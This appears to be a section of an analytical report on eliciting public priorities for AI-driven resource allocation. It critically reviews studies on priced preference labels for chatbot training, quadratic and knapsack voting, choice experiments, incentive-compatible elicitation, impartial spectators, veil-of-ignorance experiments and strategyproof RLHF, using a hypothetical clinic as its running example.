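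For part of the dataset, Whitfill and Slocum set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and asked labellers to value other improvements relative to it, so these figures aren't prices. They also paid labellers about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another. The bonuses reward care, but they also reward a labeller for naming the figure she expects others to name, even if her own priorities are different.

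Whitfill and Slocum give two examples to show that the figures make sense. In one, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" but one was more formal and informative, and a labeller valued the improvement at 0.13. In the other, the better answer explained common data structures while the worse one read only "#NAME?", and a labeller valued the improvement at 6.34. Spreadsheets display this error when they can't interpret a formula, so the 6.34 may reflect a fault in the data file.

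There is better evidence that the figures contain useful information. A model trained on them predicted unseen figures with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons, so the figures followed a pattern that a model could learn. That pattern need not be importance, because figures that rose with the length of the better answer would also be predictable.

### Whether prices led to better models

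In the first of three experiments, labellers judged two models whose answers differed on only three prompts. They chose and priced the better answer to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the prices favoured a labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, while training on the choices did so in 83.3%.

The two methods favoured the same model in 353 of the 401 cases. For the 48 where they differed, the published percentages imply that the prices were right in 32 and the comparisons in 4. In the other 12, the labeller liked both models equally, which counted as a success for either method.

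Choosing between the two models is a small version of the clinic's problem, since either choice means accepting a worse answer somewhere. The test has two weaknesses. The same people gave both the prices and the overall verdicts, without paying for either, so the test shows only that their hypothetical answers were consistent with each other. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which can make a result look stronger than it would in a fresh trial.

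In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers and gave every answer an exact value. Training on the size of the differences produced answers with a 50% higher average reward than training only on which answer was better. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the other method did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that exact values would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many, although the step counts support about a seventh. People don't supply exact values, so the experiment suggests what prices could achieve if labellers made no errors.

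The third experiment trained a chatbot on the real CardinalPrefs data. Its results are more modest.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with higher-priced cases counting for more | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, with cases counting by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only where the better answer has more substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
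| Same, only where the better answer has better style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices got about as many cases right overall, but did better on important ones and worse on style. An allocator would hope for this pattern, since it gives up small improvements for larger ones. However, the differences are only a few points, and Whitfill and Slocum don't report margins of error. The results also depend heavily on a setting that limits how far training may move the model from its starting point. With a looser setting, the price-trained model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, against 50% for the other model. With a tighter setting, both did so only 34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

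Pricing chatbot answers is also easier than pricing care. Some people will refuse to say what an hour with a dying relative is worth, or will type a huge number in protest. A hospital that discards these answers leaves out the people who object most to putting a price on care, and one that records a refusal as £0 treats a strong objection as indifference. People who answer willingly may still name lower prices because they have less money, as in the merged town of Ashby and Barton.

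### Votes that become more expensive

Quadratic voting deals with unequal wealth by giving everyone the same number of credits. Casting $n$ votes for or against an option costs $n^2$ credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Economists first proposed quadratic voting with real money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that voters in the original scheme could buy as many votes as they liked, and that each voter's payment went to the other voters. A later version replaced the money with credits and gave each voter the same number, so that rich people couldn't buy more influence.

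The rising price is there to make people spread their votes. Suppose that every vote cost one credit and each vote had the same chance of making a difference. An Ashby supporter, who values callbacks at 9, interpreters at 3 and follow-up calls at 4, would do best to put all 100 votes on callbacks. The clinic would learn what she likes most and nothing about the rest. Under quadratic pricing, each further vote for callbacks costs more than the last, so at some point she gets more for her credits elsewhere. If an option is worth $u_j$ to her and she has $B$ credits, she solves

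$$\max_v \sum_j u_j v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j v_j^2 \le B,$$

and the answer is

$$v_j = u_j \sqrt{\frac{B}{\sum_k u_k^2}}.$$

With 100 credits, she would ideally cast votes in proportion to the values, which gives 8.7, 2.9 and 3.9. She can only cast whole votes, so her best option is 9, 3 and 3, which uses 99 credits.

| Service | Ashby supporter: value | Ashby supporter: votes (credits) | Barton supporter: value | Barton supporter: votes (credits) |
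|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks | 9 | 9 (81) | 3 | 3 (9) |
| Interpreters | 3 | 3 (9) | 9 | 9 (81) |
| Follow-up calls | 4 | 3 (9) | 4 | 3 (9) |

Each Ashby supporter gives the callback plan 12 votes in total and the interpreter plan 6, while each Barton supporter does the reverse. The two towns looked identical when residents could only agree or disagree, but their votes now differ, so the clinic can choose the right plan for each. Rounding still hides an Ashby supporter's preference for follow-up calls over interpreters, because the supporter casts three votes for each.

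But a fixed budget, like rescaling people's prices, hides whether one person cares more than another about everything. In the merged town, credits would stop Ashby's residents from winning just because they have more money, but would also hide any real difference in need.

The way an organiser divides the list into items also affects the vote totals. A Barton resident who spends all her credits on interpreters can buy 10 votes. If the ballot lists interpreters for appointments and interpreters for phone calls separately, she can buy 7 votes for each, 14 in total, with 98 credits. A clinic that added the two totals would think that support for interpreters had risen by 40%.

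Voters can exploit the pricing by working together. A person who casts 8 votes for callbacks spends 64 credits. If she and a friend cast 4 each, they spend 32 in total and can use the other 32 on something the friend wants. Georgescu and colleagues consider such collusion the method's most worrying weakness.

The theory behind quadratic voting also assumes that each extra vote has the same chance of changing the result. Votes change nothing in a survey that nobody will act on, so only a test can show whether people still spend their credits carefully.

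### Do credits predict what people do?

The best test is *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024). In October 2018 it asked 3,551 American adults about ten issues, including gun control, abortion and the minimum wage, and randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. One group used an ordinary rating scale from strong opposition to strong support. A second group used the same scale and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes.

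All respondents then entered a lottery in which 40 people would win $100. They decided in advance how much of the prize would go to an advocacy group on either side of the debates about gun control and immigration, and they could keep the rest. As far as they knew, a donation therefore had roughly a one in a hundred chance of costing them money. The researchers couldn't make the donations, because regulations prevented them from using tax-exempt research funds for political purposes, so the winners kept the full amount.

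For each method, Cavaillé and colleagues estimated how much donations differed between people at opposite ends of the scale. The difference was larger for quadratic votes than for ordinary ratings, and was statistically significant for both gun control and immigration. On a rating scale, a large share of respondents said they strongly supported gun control, whether or not they would donate to support it. When they had to buy votes from a limited budget, those who cared less tended to buy fewer.

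Four months later, the researchers contacted some respondents again and gave them other ways to act, such as writing comments for a letter to the Senate about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. On all four later measures, the estimated effect for quadratic votes was at least twice that for ratings, though these estimates are less certain because the sample was smaller (1,569 people). The importance question also seemed to improve on plain ratings, by up to 50%, but the improvement was never statistically significant. In the follow-up, the researchers couldn't rule out that the importance question worked as well as quadratic voting.

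These results suggest that limited credits can improve cost-free answers. But the method of comparison favours scales on which few people choose the extremes. Hardly anyone bought more than seven votes on one issue, so the top of the quadratic scale represents people who spent about half their budget on it, whereas anyone can tick "strongly favour". Quadratic votes are good at identifying the people who care most, but they may not predict a typical person's donation much better. Cavaillé and colleagues also report that noise in the answers increased along with useful information.

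The credits also revealed more self-interest. Most men and women strongly supported equal pay on the rating scale, but women bought more votes for it. People who had recently had a child, or planned to, also spent more credits on parental leave. This would help an allocator learn who needs a service, as long as those people are well represented among the voters.

Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) compared quadratic surveys with rating scales in two online experiments and found that the budget and the rising price were both necessary. When it removed either one, the results no longer differed significantly from ratings. This fits the theory, since people facing linear prices have a reason to put their whole budget on their favourite option, but it doesn't prove that the simpler versions work no better than ratings.

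### The effort of using credits

In Cavaillé and colleagues' study, 6% of people assigned to quadratic voting dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. The researchers found no sign that any particular kind of person was more likely to drop out. Not counting a 90-second video explaining the credits, those who stayed took about as long to answer as people who rated both their support for each issue and its importance. The researchers warn that 100 credits may be too few for some respondents and too many for others. Someone with too few may cut votes at random to stay within the budget.

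A longer list of options makes the arithmetic harder, and a health service could easily have 24. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Identifying Preferences Is Harder Than You Think* (2025) describes an interface that lets people sort the options into categories before they vote, then shows the price of each choice and the credits they have left. Wellings et al. (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, tested similar displays for a simpler system in which people distribute points. These tools help with the arithmetic, but people still have to decide whether an interpreter matters more than a phone call.

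A city council can also try the method on a small scale first. Bassetti, Chen and Dias ran a pilot that compared quadratic votes with rating scales in municipal decision-making. They describe it as a feasibility study, so it is more useful for learning how to run such a vote than for judging whether the vote leads to better decisions.

### Voting on how a chatbot should behave

Inclusive.AI, one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded, gave people limited votes on how an AI model should behave. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 114 people in the United States. Participants considered GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other, and voted on how to improve such interpretations.

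The researchers randomly assigned participants to quadratic voting or to weighted voting, in which people divide their voting power among the options and, unlike in quadratic voting, each extra vote for an option uses no more tokens than the last. In half of the groups, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the others, a fifth of the participants held four-fifths of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. The table shows the average share of a participant's tokens that went to each option.

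| Option | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, unequal tokens | Weighted, equal tokens | Weighted, unequal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide more specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Analyse the speakers' emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| Let users give feedback | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |

The columns add up to less than 100%, possibly because some people didn't use all their tokens. The four options rank in the same order in every group, and with only 26 to 30 people per group, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. These results therefore give little support to Sharma and colleagues' claim that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The averages also count each participant equally, so they don't show which option would have won with the large token holders' extra power included.

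Most of the evidence is about what participants thought of the process. Average satisfaction was between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5 in all four groups. People were less worried about unexpected outcomes when they used quadratic voting or had equal tokens, and equal tokens also made the process seem more politically equal. OpenAI summarised the project accurately when it wrote that people perceived such methods as more democratic and fair. Sharma and colleagues also claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than one person, one vote would have. Their trial couldn't test this because no group used one person, one vote.

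Perceived fairness makes people more likely to accept a decision, but it doesn't show that the tokens captured anyone's priorities correctly. Some participants also doubted that developers would act on the result. Only the tokens were scarce, since a developer could provide more facts, analyse emotions and add a feedback button without giving up any of them. A clinic with 100 hours has to drop one of its services.

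### Dividing a budget among priced options

In knapsack voting, each option has a price, and a voter chooses any set of options that fits the budget. Participatory value evaluation applies the same idea to public policy, and participants also see what each option is expected to achieve.

In the clinic example, residents would choose among callbacks (60 hours), interpreters (50) and follow-up calls (40) within a budget of 100 hours. An Ashby supporter would pick callbacks and follow-up calls, and a Barton supporter would pick interpreters and follow-up calls. The clinic would learn which plan each town wants without asking anyone to give a service a numerical value.

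The answers are still ordinal. An Ashby resident who valued callbacks at 9 and interpreters at 8 would choose the same set as one who valued them at 9 and 3. The difference matters only when the budget or prices change.

Prices can change the vote even when nobody's values change. Suppose callbacks need 61 hours, one more than the clinic estimated. Callbacks and follow-up calls would then take 101 hours together, one more than the clinic has. The Ashby supporter would do best to choose callbacks alone, as she did when they took 70 hours. Support for follow-up calls in Ashby would fall from 90% to zero, and 39 hours would go unused. An organiser could check for this by repeating the vote with slightly different prices, or by letting people fund part of a service.

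Partial funding can produce a result that no one chose. If residents divide the hours themselves, their average division always fits the budget, because every individual division does. This is an advantage over approval votes, which added up to 150 hours for the clinic. But suppose half the residents choose 60 hours of callbacks and 40 of follow-up calls, and the other half choose 50 hours of interpreters and 40 of follow-up calls. The average is 30 hours of callbacks, 25 of interpreters and 40 of follow-up calls. The clinic could then return only half the calls about worsening symptoms on the same day.

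To find a good compromise, a planner needs to know how people feel about budgets other than their favourite. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) studies this by asking people to compare pairs of budgets. It also notes that simpler voting formats take less effort but record preferences in less detail.

Experiments with voters support this. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), participants tried six formats and felt that ranking options or distributing points represented their views better than other formats did. But the formats scored only 1.71 to 3.25 on a five-point scale for ease. Some participants wanted more points to show finer differences, while others found too much freedom overwhelming. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) timed voters and tested whether they could recall simple facts about the vote they had just cast. Voters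 were slowest when they had to consider value for money, and distributing points was among the next slowest.

That is awkward for an allocator, who most needs to know which services give value for money. She could ask residents only how much they value each service and have a computer divide their answers by cost. This would be easier for residents, but they would no longer see the trade-off and might again say that everything is very important.

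### Working out a rate of exchange

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between packages that differ in several ways at once, rather than giving numbers. Researchers infer from their choices how much of one thing people would give up for another. The kidney-patient surveys and Bremer and Bürgisser's spending packages work in much the same way.

Suppose a clinic offers people with long-term illnesses two plans. Plan A has two more home visits a month than plan B but a longer wait for a first appointment. When the wait is two weeks longer, 73% choose plan A. When it is four weeks longer, only 38% do. Let $b$ be the value of an extra visit and $c$ the harm of an extra week's wait. The formula that turns win rates into gaps in value under the Bradley-Terry model then gives

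$$2b - 2c = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0, \qquad 2b - 4c = \ln\frac{0.38}{0.62} \approx -0.5.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $2c = 1.5$, so $c = 0.75$ and $b = 1.25$. The rate of exchange is

$$\frac{b}{c} = \frac{1.25}{0.75} \approx 1.7,$$

which means that respondents would accept about 1.7 weeks of extra waiting for one more visit. A real study would include more features and many more choices, and would estimate all the values together.

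The clinic can now compare uses of its staff. If cutting the wait by a week takes as many staff hours as two extra visits, the visits are the better use, because respondents value two of them as much as a wait about 3.3 weeks shorter. The rate also avoids one of the problems with inferring strength from win rates. If respondents chose twice as erratically, $b$ and $c$ would both halve, but their ratio would stay the same.

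The calculation assumes that every week matters equally, which is unlikely. Going from one week to three may be a nuisance, while going from 30 to 32 could be dangerous, or hardly noticeable after such a long wait. Many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients used cut-offs, and someone who considers any wait over 12 weeks unacceptable doesn't have a single rate of exchange. Researchers can estimate separate values for different waits, but only for those included in the survey.

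The calculation also fails for a person who refuses to trade. If a respondent always chooses the shorter wait, however many visits she would lose, no number of visits is worth an extra week of waiting to her. When researchers pool her choices with everyone else's, her refusal only lowers the average value of a visit. As Cavaillé and colleagues note, methods based on bundles estimate the preferences of a group, not those of each person in it. The rate of 1.7 weeks could describe nearly everyone, or it could fall between people who would accept almost any wait for more visits and people who won't wait a day longer.

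*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* describes a study in which choosing between packages took less mental effort than dividing a fixed sum between two programmes, but dividing the sum gave more detail about people's priorities. A clinic could ask people to choose between plans to narrow them down, then ask a smaller group to divide the hours.

*Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) used a discrete choice experiment with people who influence real programmes. In each of 12 tasks, they chose which of three hypothetical schemes to promote physical activity they would like their organisation to adopt. They also predicted the results of schemes that reward exercise with donations to charity, and earned money if a prediction came within 5% of the true figure. The researchers could pay for accurate predictions because they knew the results, but they had no correct answer for checking people's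 priorities. Choosing a scheme also didn't commit an organisation to running it.

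## Designs in which answers have real consequences

An experimenter can hold people to their answers. If a woman says that a steak is worth £6 to her, he can sell it to her for £6. But if she knows in advance that she will pay whatever she names, she has a good reason to name less. To get honest answers, he has to give her answer real consequences without giving her a reason to understate the value.

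### Stating a price without setting it

Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule, proposed in 1964, a buyer's answer does not affect the price. She states the most she would pay for a steak, $w$, and the experimenter then draws a price $p$ at random. If $w$ is at least $p$, she buys the steak and pays $p$. Otherwise, she buys nothing.

Suppose the steak is worth £6 to her, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £10. If she says £4 and the price comes out at £5, she misses a purchase that would have left her £1 better off. If she says £8 and the price comes out at £7, she has to pay £7 for something worth £6 to her. Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she can't gain by giving a figure other than £6.

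If her true value is $v$ and the highest possible price is $M$, her expected gain from stating $w$ is

$$\int_0^w \frac{v-p}{M}\,dp = \frac{1}{M}\left(vw - \frac{w^2}{2}\right),$$

which is largest when $w = v$.

| Price she states | Chance that she buys | Average price if she buys | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | 30% | £1.50 | £1.35 |
| £5 | 50% | £2.50 | £1.75 |
| £6 (the truth) | 60% | £3.00 | £1.80 |
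| £7 | 70% | £3.50 | £1.75 |
| £10 | 100% | £5.00 | £1.00 |

A participant does best by answering honestly, but an answer that is £1 out costs her only 5p on average. Someone who finds the rule confusing therefore loses little by guessing.

In theory, the range of possible prices shouldn't affect the values people state, but in practice it does. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing experimental evidence that stated values shift with the distribution from which the experimenter draws the price. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports the same problem among sellers, whose asking prices tended to depend on the highest price the experimenter might offer. This may be partly because people don't understand the rule. In *The Role of Confidence in Truthful Revelation of Private Values*, Parkhurst and Nowell (2014) told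 buyers and sellers what an item was worth to them, so that a truthful bid was easy to recognise. More confident participants bid truthfully more often.

Whitfill and Slocum would have preferred to charge their labellers for better chatbot answers. This rule would not have worked in their study, because the labellers had already read both answers by the time they named a price, and nobody will pay for an answer she has already read for free. A developer would have to sell something the labeller doesn't yet have, such as a month's use of the model that gives the better answers.

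The rule works best for goods that one person can buy and use. The blog Healthcare Economist describes a field experiment that used the rule to measure what 822 people would pay for HIV self-tests. A shared timetable at a clinic is harder to sell this way, because one resident can't buy it without imposing it on everyone else. Even an honest bid depends on the bidder's wealth as well as their need, so it can't be used alone to measure need.

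### Carrying out one choice among many

Random implementation doesn't require a price. People make a series of choices, knowing that the experimenter will draw one at random and carry it out. Suppose a resident chooses one timetable from each of ten pairs, and the clinic promises to follow one of her ten choices for a week. Whichever pair is drawn, she does best if she has chosen the timetable she prefers, so she has a reason to answer every question as if it were the only one. The clinic has to commit only one week.

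This reasoning assumes that she judges each question separately. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may deliberately choose the first patient on one question and the second on another, so that the draw works like a coin toss. A researcher might record her answers as inconsistent even though they follow from a clear view about fairness.

An experimenter can also randomly select which people to pay, instead of which questions to pay for. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* (March, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) found that large payoffs motivated participants in a big internet experiment even though their chance of being paid was tiny and unknown to them. *Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!* (Mitani and Hanaki, 2025) makes a similar recommendation after an online donation experiment with over 1,300 people in Japan. Paying one person in a hundred £1,000 costs the same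 on average as paying everyone £10. This makes large prizes more affordable, which is useful because Holt and Laury's participants became much more cautious only when large prizes were real.

In the best direct test, *Testing the effectiveness of lottery incentives in online experiments* (Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis, 2024), shoppers bid on steaks under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule. In one group every bid counted, and the researchers mailed out the steaks. In other groups only a fraction of the bids counted. According to *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024), bids were no different when the chance of counting was one in ten or even one in a hundred. The same paper adds that nobody had yet run this comparison online with members of the public sharing small sums with a stranger. That evidence would be useful for designing an AI allocator, because shoppers bidding on their own food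 don't have to weigh anyone else's claim.

### Choices or written instructions

People can guide an AI system by deciding example cases or by writing down what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods with real money at stake. They recruited American adults online and analysed 267 of the 296 who finished, excluding six whose instructions contained no useful information and 23 who had pasted in text.

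Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for her in similar problems. She could look back at her choices while writing. Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one agent and the instructions to another, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. Finally, the participant made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many each agent had predicted.

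For the bonus payment, the researchers drew one of four sets of decisions about the new lotteries: the first agent's, the second agent's, those of whichever agent the participant had picked to act for her, and her own. They then drew one decision from that set and played the chosen lottery for real. Participants earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing. The first 13 choices never paid anything directly, but they taught an agent that might later decide the participant's bonus. This put her in a position close to that of a resident whose answers train an allocation system.

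| What the AI agent had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The AI agent's predictions were three percentage points more accurate with the choices than with the instructions, a gap that is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from harder questions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% correctly, so the AI agent was not unusually good at learning from the choices.

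Ellis and Huang think people struggle to put their preferences into words. Instructions an AI model wrote from people's choices were about six times as long as people's own, and predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. The gap between people's choices and their own instructions was also wider among those who often broke the standard rules of rational choice under risk, perhaps because their preferences take more explaining. Still, instructions did better than choices for 28% of participants. Few people knew which would predict them better. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better agent, which isn't reliably more than half.

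The experiment can't show whether real stakes improve answers, because it compares two ways of communicating, choices and instructions, and both could affect the bonus. It also judged them by how well they predicted later choices, which favors earlier choices. If someone writes "never risk ending up with nothing" and then takes such a risk, Ellis and Huang would count the instruction as a failure, but a hospital might reasonably prefer to follow the instruction and treat the choice as a lapse.

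An allocator's designer would do well to ask people to decide at least a few hard cases as well as endorse principles. She would also have to specify which to follow when the two conflict, since models differ on this. When an agent had both kinds of information and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

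### The case for deciders with nothing to lose

A personal stake can make an answer worse when the question is how to divide something among other people. Food-transport drivers might favour shorter trips, and a resident who needs an interpreter at the clinic has a reason to put interpreters first. Similarly, one reason to trust a judge's verdict is that she doesn't stand to win or lose money by it, since her salary is the same whatever she decides.

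Economists study such judgments by asking an impartial spectator, a third party with nothing to gain, to divide real money between two strangers. For *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. They also hired 1,334 workers for small online tasks and matched them in pairs. One worker in each pair initially received $6 and the other nothing. A spectator could move money between them, and within a few days the workers received the amounts she chose. The researchers stressed to the spectators that their choices, unlike answers to an ordinary survey, would have real consequences.

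The researchers randomly gave each spectator one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the second, the more productive worker had got it. In the third, a lottery had decided again, but giving the unlucky worker a dollar meant taking two from the lucky one. Splitting the money equally therefore left them with $2 each, and the other $2 disappeared.

Across all three situations, 53% of spectators divided the money equally and 24% left the division unchanged. They accepted much more inequality when it came from productivity than when it came from luck. They accepted almost as much inequality when redistribution wasted no money as when it did, which is a problem for the idea that real consequences make people count costs. One possible explanation is that the workers bore the loss, so spectators gave up nothing by insisting on equality. Spectators may also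 have thought fairness was worth $2. Almås and colleagues didn't include a group of spectators who paid for the waste themselves, or a group whose decisions were hypothetical, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right or what the real consequences changed.

Impartial people also disagree. In Norway 63% of spectators divided the money equally, compared with 42% in the United States. The difference between the two workers' incomes averaged 24% of the total among Norwegian spectators and 43% among Americans. The gap between the countries was larger than the gap between conservatives and others within either country. A developer who trained an allocation system on impartial spectators' judgments would still have to decide which population to draw the spectators from.

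### Choosing before knowing your place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed another route to impartiality, in which people choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Unlike a spectator, a person behind the veil will have to live with the result, but she can't design the rules to favour herself. Rawls thought that people would then protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought that they would choose the rules that produced the most welfare overall.

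*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees and earned a larger bonus for a larger harvest. Some players' fields held many more trees than others. Participants chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, which would either help the players who were worst off at the start or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

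In the largest study run as a written task, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as among people who knew their field. If half the people who knew their field would have chosen that principle, about 72% would have done so behind the veil. The odds were also higher behind the veil in three of the other studies, by a factor of between 2.2 and 9.3. In the fifth study, the researchers removed the descriptions, called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", left only charts of who got what, and found no reliable effect. People therefore seem to have responded partly to the words "most disadvantaged", and wording could also affect the answers to such a question in a hospital.

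After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle she would choose for another round. Some people now stood to gain by switching principles. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and now held a good field, 66% kept their principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now held a poor field, only about three in ten kept their principle, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

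Choosing to help the worst-off behind the veil appeared to reduce a participant's average bonus, because the four fields were equally likely and the principle that collected more trees paid more on average. A purely selfish person might still choose to help the worst-off as insurance, but attitudes to risk explained little of the variation in choices. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for far more, about half of the variation in the first study. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just voted to help the worst-off is likely to call it fair.

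The other three members of each group were computer programs, though participants believed they were human. In the first study, the researchers paid everyone the full £1.50 harvest bonus whatever they chose, so that nobody lost money by being generous. The second study did the same. In another study, Weidinger and colleagues told participants truthfully that the others were bots. The veil still made participants more likely to help the worst-off, although no other person could benefit. So the experiments measure the effect of stakes that people believed in. This method is fine for research, but a public body couldn't use it for long before residents found out.

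### When a stake is a reason to misreport

Once people care about a shared result, they may also exaggerate to get the one they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine this problem for RLHF with several raters. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

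One of their examples applies easily to the clinic. Plan A provides moderately good callbacks and interpreting, while plan B provides better callbacks but no interpreting. The first resident cares only about callbacks and the second only about interpreting. The system picks the plan with the higher total value, so the first resident pretends that interpreters bother her.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
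| True value to the first resident | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second resident | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value the first resident reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total that the system calculates | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When the first resident lies, her own value rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the second resident's value falls to zero, and the true total falls by a quarter. In a more extreme example, one dishonest rater makes an existing method choose a model that is almost worthless to everyone.

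Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no reason to misreport, will in some cases deliver at most $1/k$ of the available value. Their proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, under which a strategyproof rule can only follow one person's wishes, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of those kinds.

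Random implementation is one of these rules if the clinic draws one resident and carries out her favourite plan, because she then has no reason to lie. But suppose ten residents have ten different favourites, each worth 1 to its supporter and nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth 0.9 to each of them. The draw always produces a total of 1, while the shared second choice would produce 9. A majority vote between two fixed timetables is also strategyproof, and is probably the more sensible rule for a clinic. Somebody still has to choose the two timetables, though, and residents may have reason to lie if they are consulted on that choice.

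Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality, such as callbacks or interpreting, and uses the median weight for each. Exaggerating then achieves little, because a rater whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by going higher. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as she provides more comparisons.

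Two of the conditions this remedy depends on can fail when resources are scarce. First, the system must be able to raise or lower each quality without affecting the others. That may be roughly true of a chatbot's politeness and accuracy, but a clinic with 100 hours has to cut interpreting to offer more callbacks. Second, the middle rater must resemble the average one. This condition fails when, as in the earlier example, a majority who mildly prefer longer opening hours outvote a minority who care much more about interpreters.

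All of this is theory, and Kleine Buening and colleagues report no data on whether real raters lie. To lie well, a rater needs a good idea of how the system combines answers and what other people will say, and she has to care about the result. A contractor on an hourly wage, comparing two answers to a stranger's question, usually has no reason to bother, which is an advantage of cost-free judgments that their critics tend to overlook. But someone with strong political views may exaggerate to help their cause, even with no money at stake. In the experiment by Almås and colleagues, even a spectator with such views had no reason to exaggerate, because she alone decided what happened to one pair of workers. A hospital could hardly copy that arrangement, since two patients with identical needs might get different treatment from different spectators.

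### Which goods allow real stakes

Researchers cannot let a randomly drawn participant's answer decide who receives a real organ. A patient who was denied a kidney this way would have a justified complaint, and no ethics committee should approve such a study. The workers who received real money from spectators had at least agreed to take part, and they risked only a few dollars.

Money is the easiest good to use. A grant fund could set aside a small part of its budget and divide it as one randomly drawn respondent chose, within limits that the trustees had approved. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule suits cheap health goods that one person uses, such as self-tests. A study could also use small amounts of staff time. For example, the clinic could let residents choose among timetables that its clinicians already considered safe, and follow one randomly drawn choice for a week. This adds little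 risk for patients if the clinic might have adopted any of the timetables anyway.

Studies of how to allocate organs, intensive-care beds and ambulances need substitutes for real allocations. A transplant service could promise in advance that its board would vote on the rule that the public preferred. That would make the survey consequential in Carson and Groves's looser sense without making any patient's treatment depend on a draw. The service could also show respondents simulated outcomes before they judge a rule, as Liang and colleagues did with shoppers. Or it could have spectators divide real money between charities that serve different patients, although someone's view about giving £100 to kidney research may not match her view about who should get a kidney.

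*COVID-19 double jeopardy* recommends veil-of-ignorance reasoning for allocating critical medical resources, partly because people accept uncomfortable compromises more readily when they can consider them from behind the veil. The method needs no lottery and puts no patient at risk. But Weidinger and colleagues could hide people's positions because they hadn't yet assigned them. A 70-year-old woman asked to imagine that she might be any age still knows how old she is, and if her kidneys are failing, she knows that too. The service could ask healthy people about treatments they might one day need, since they don't know which patient they will be, but these people know least about the illness.
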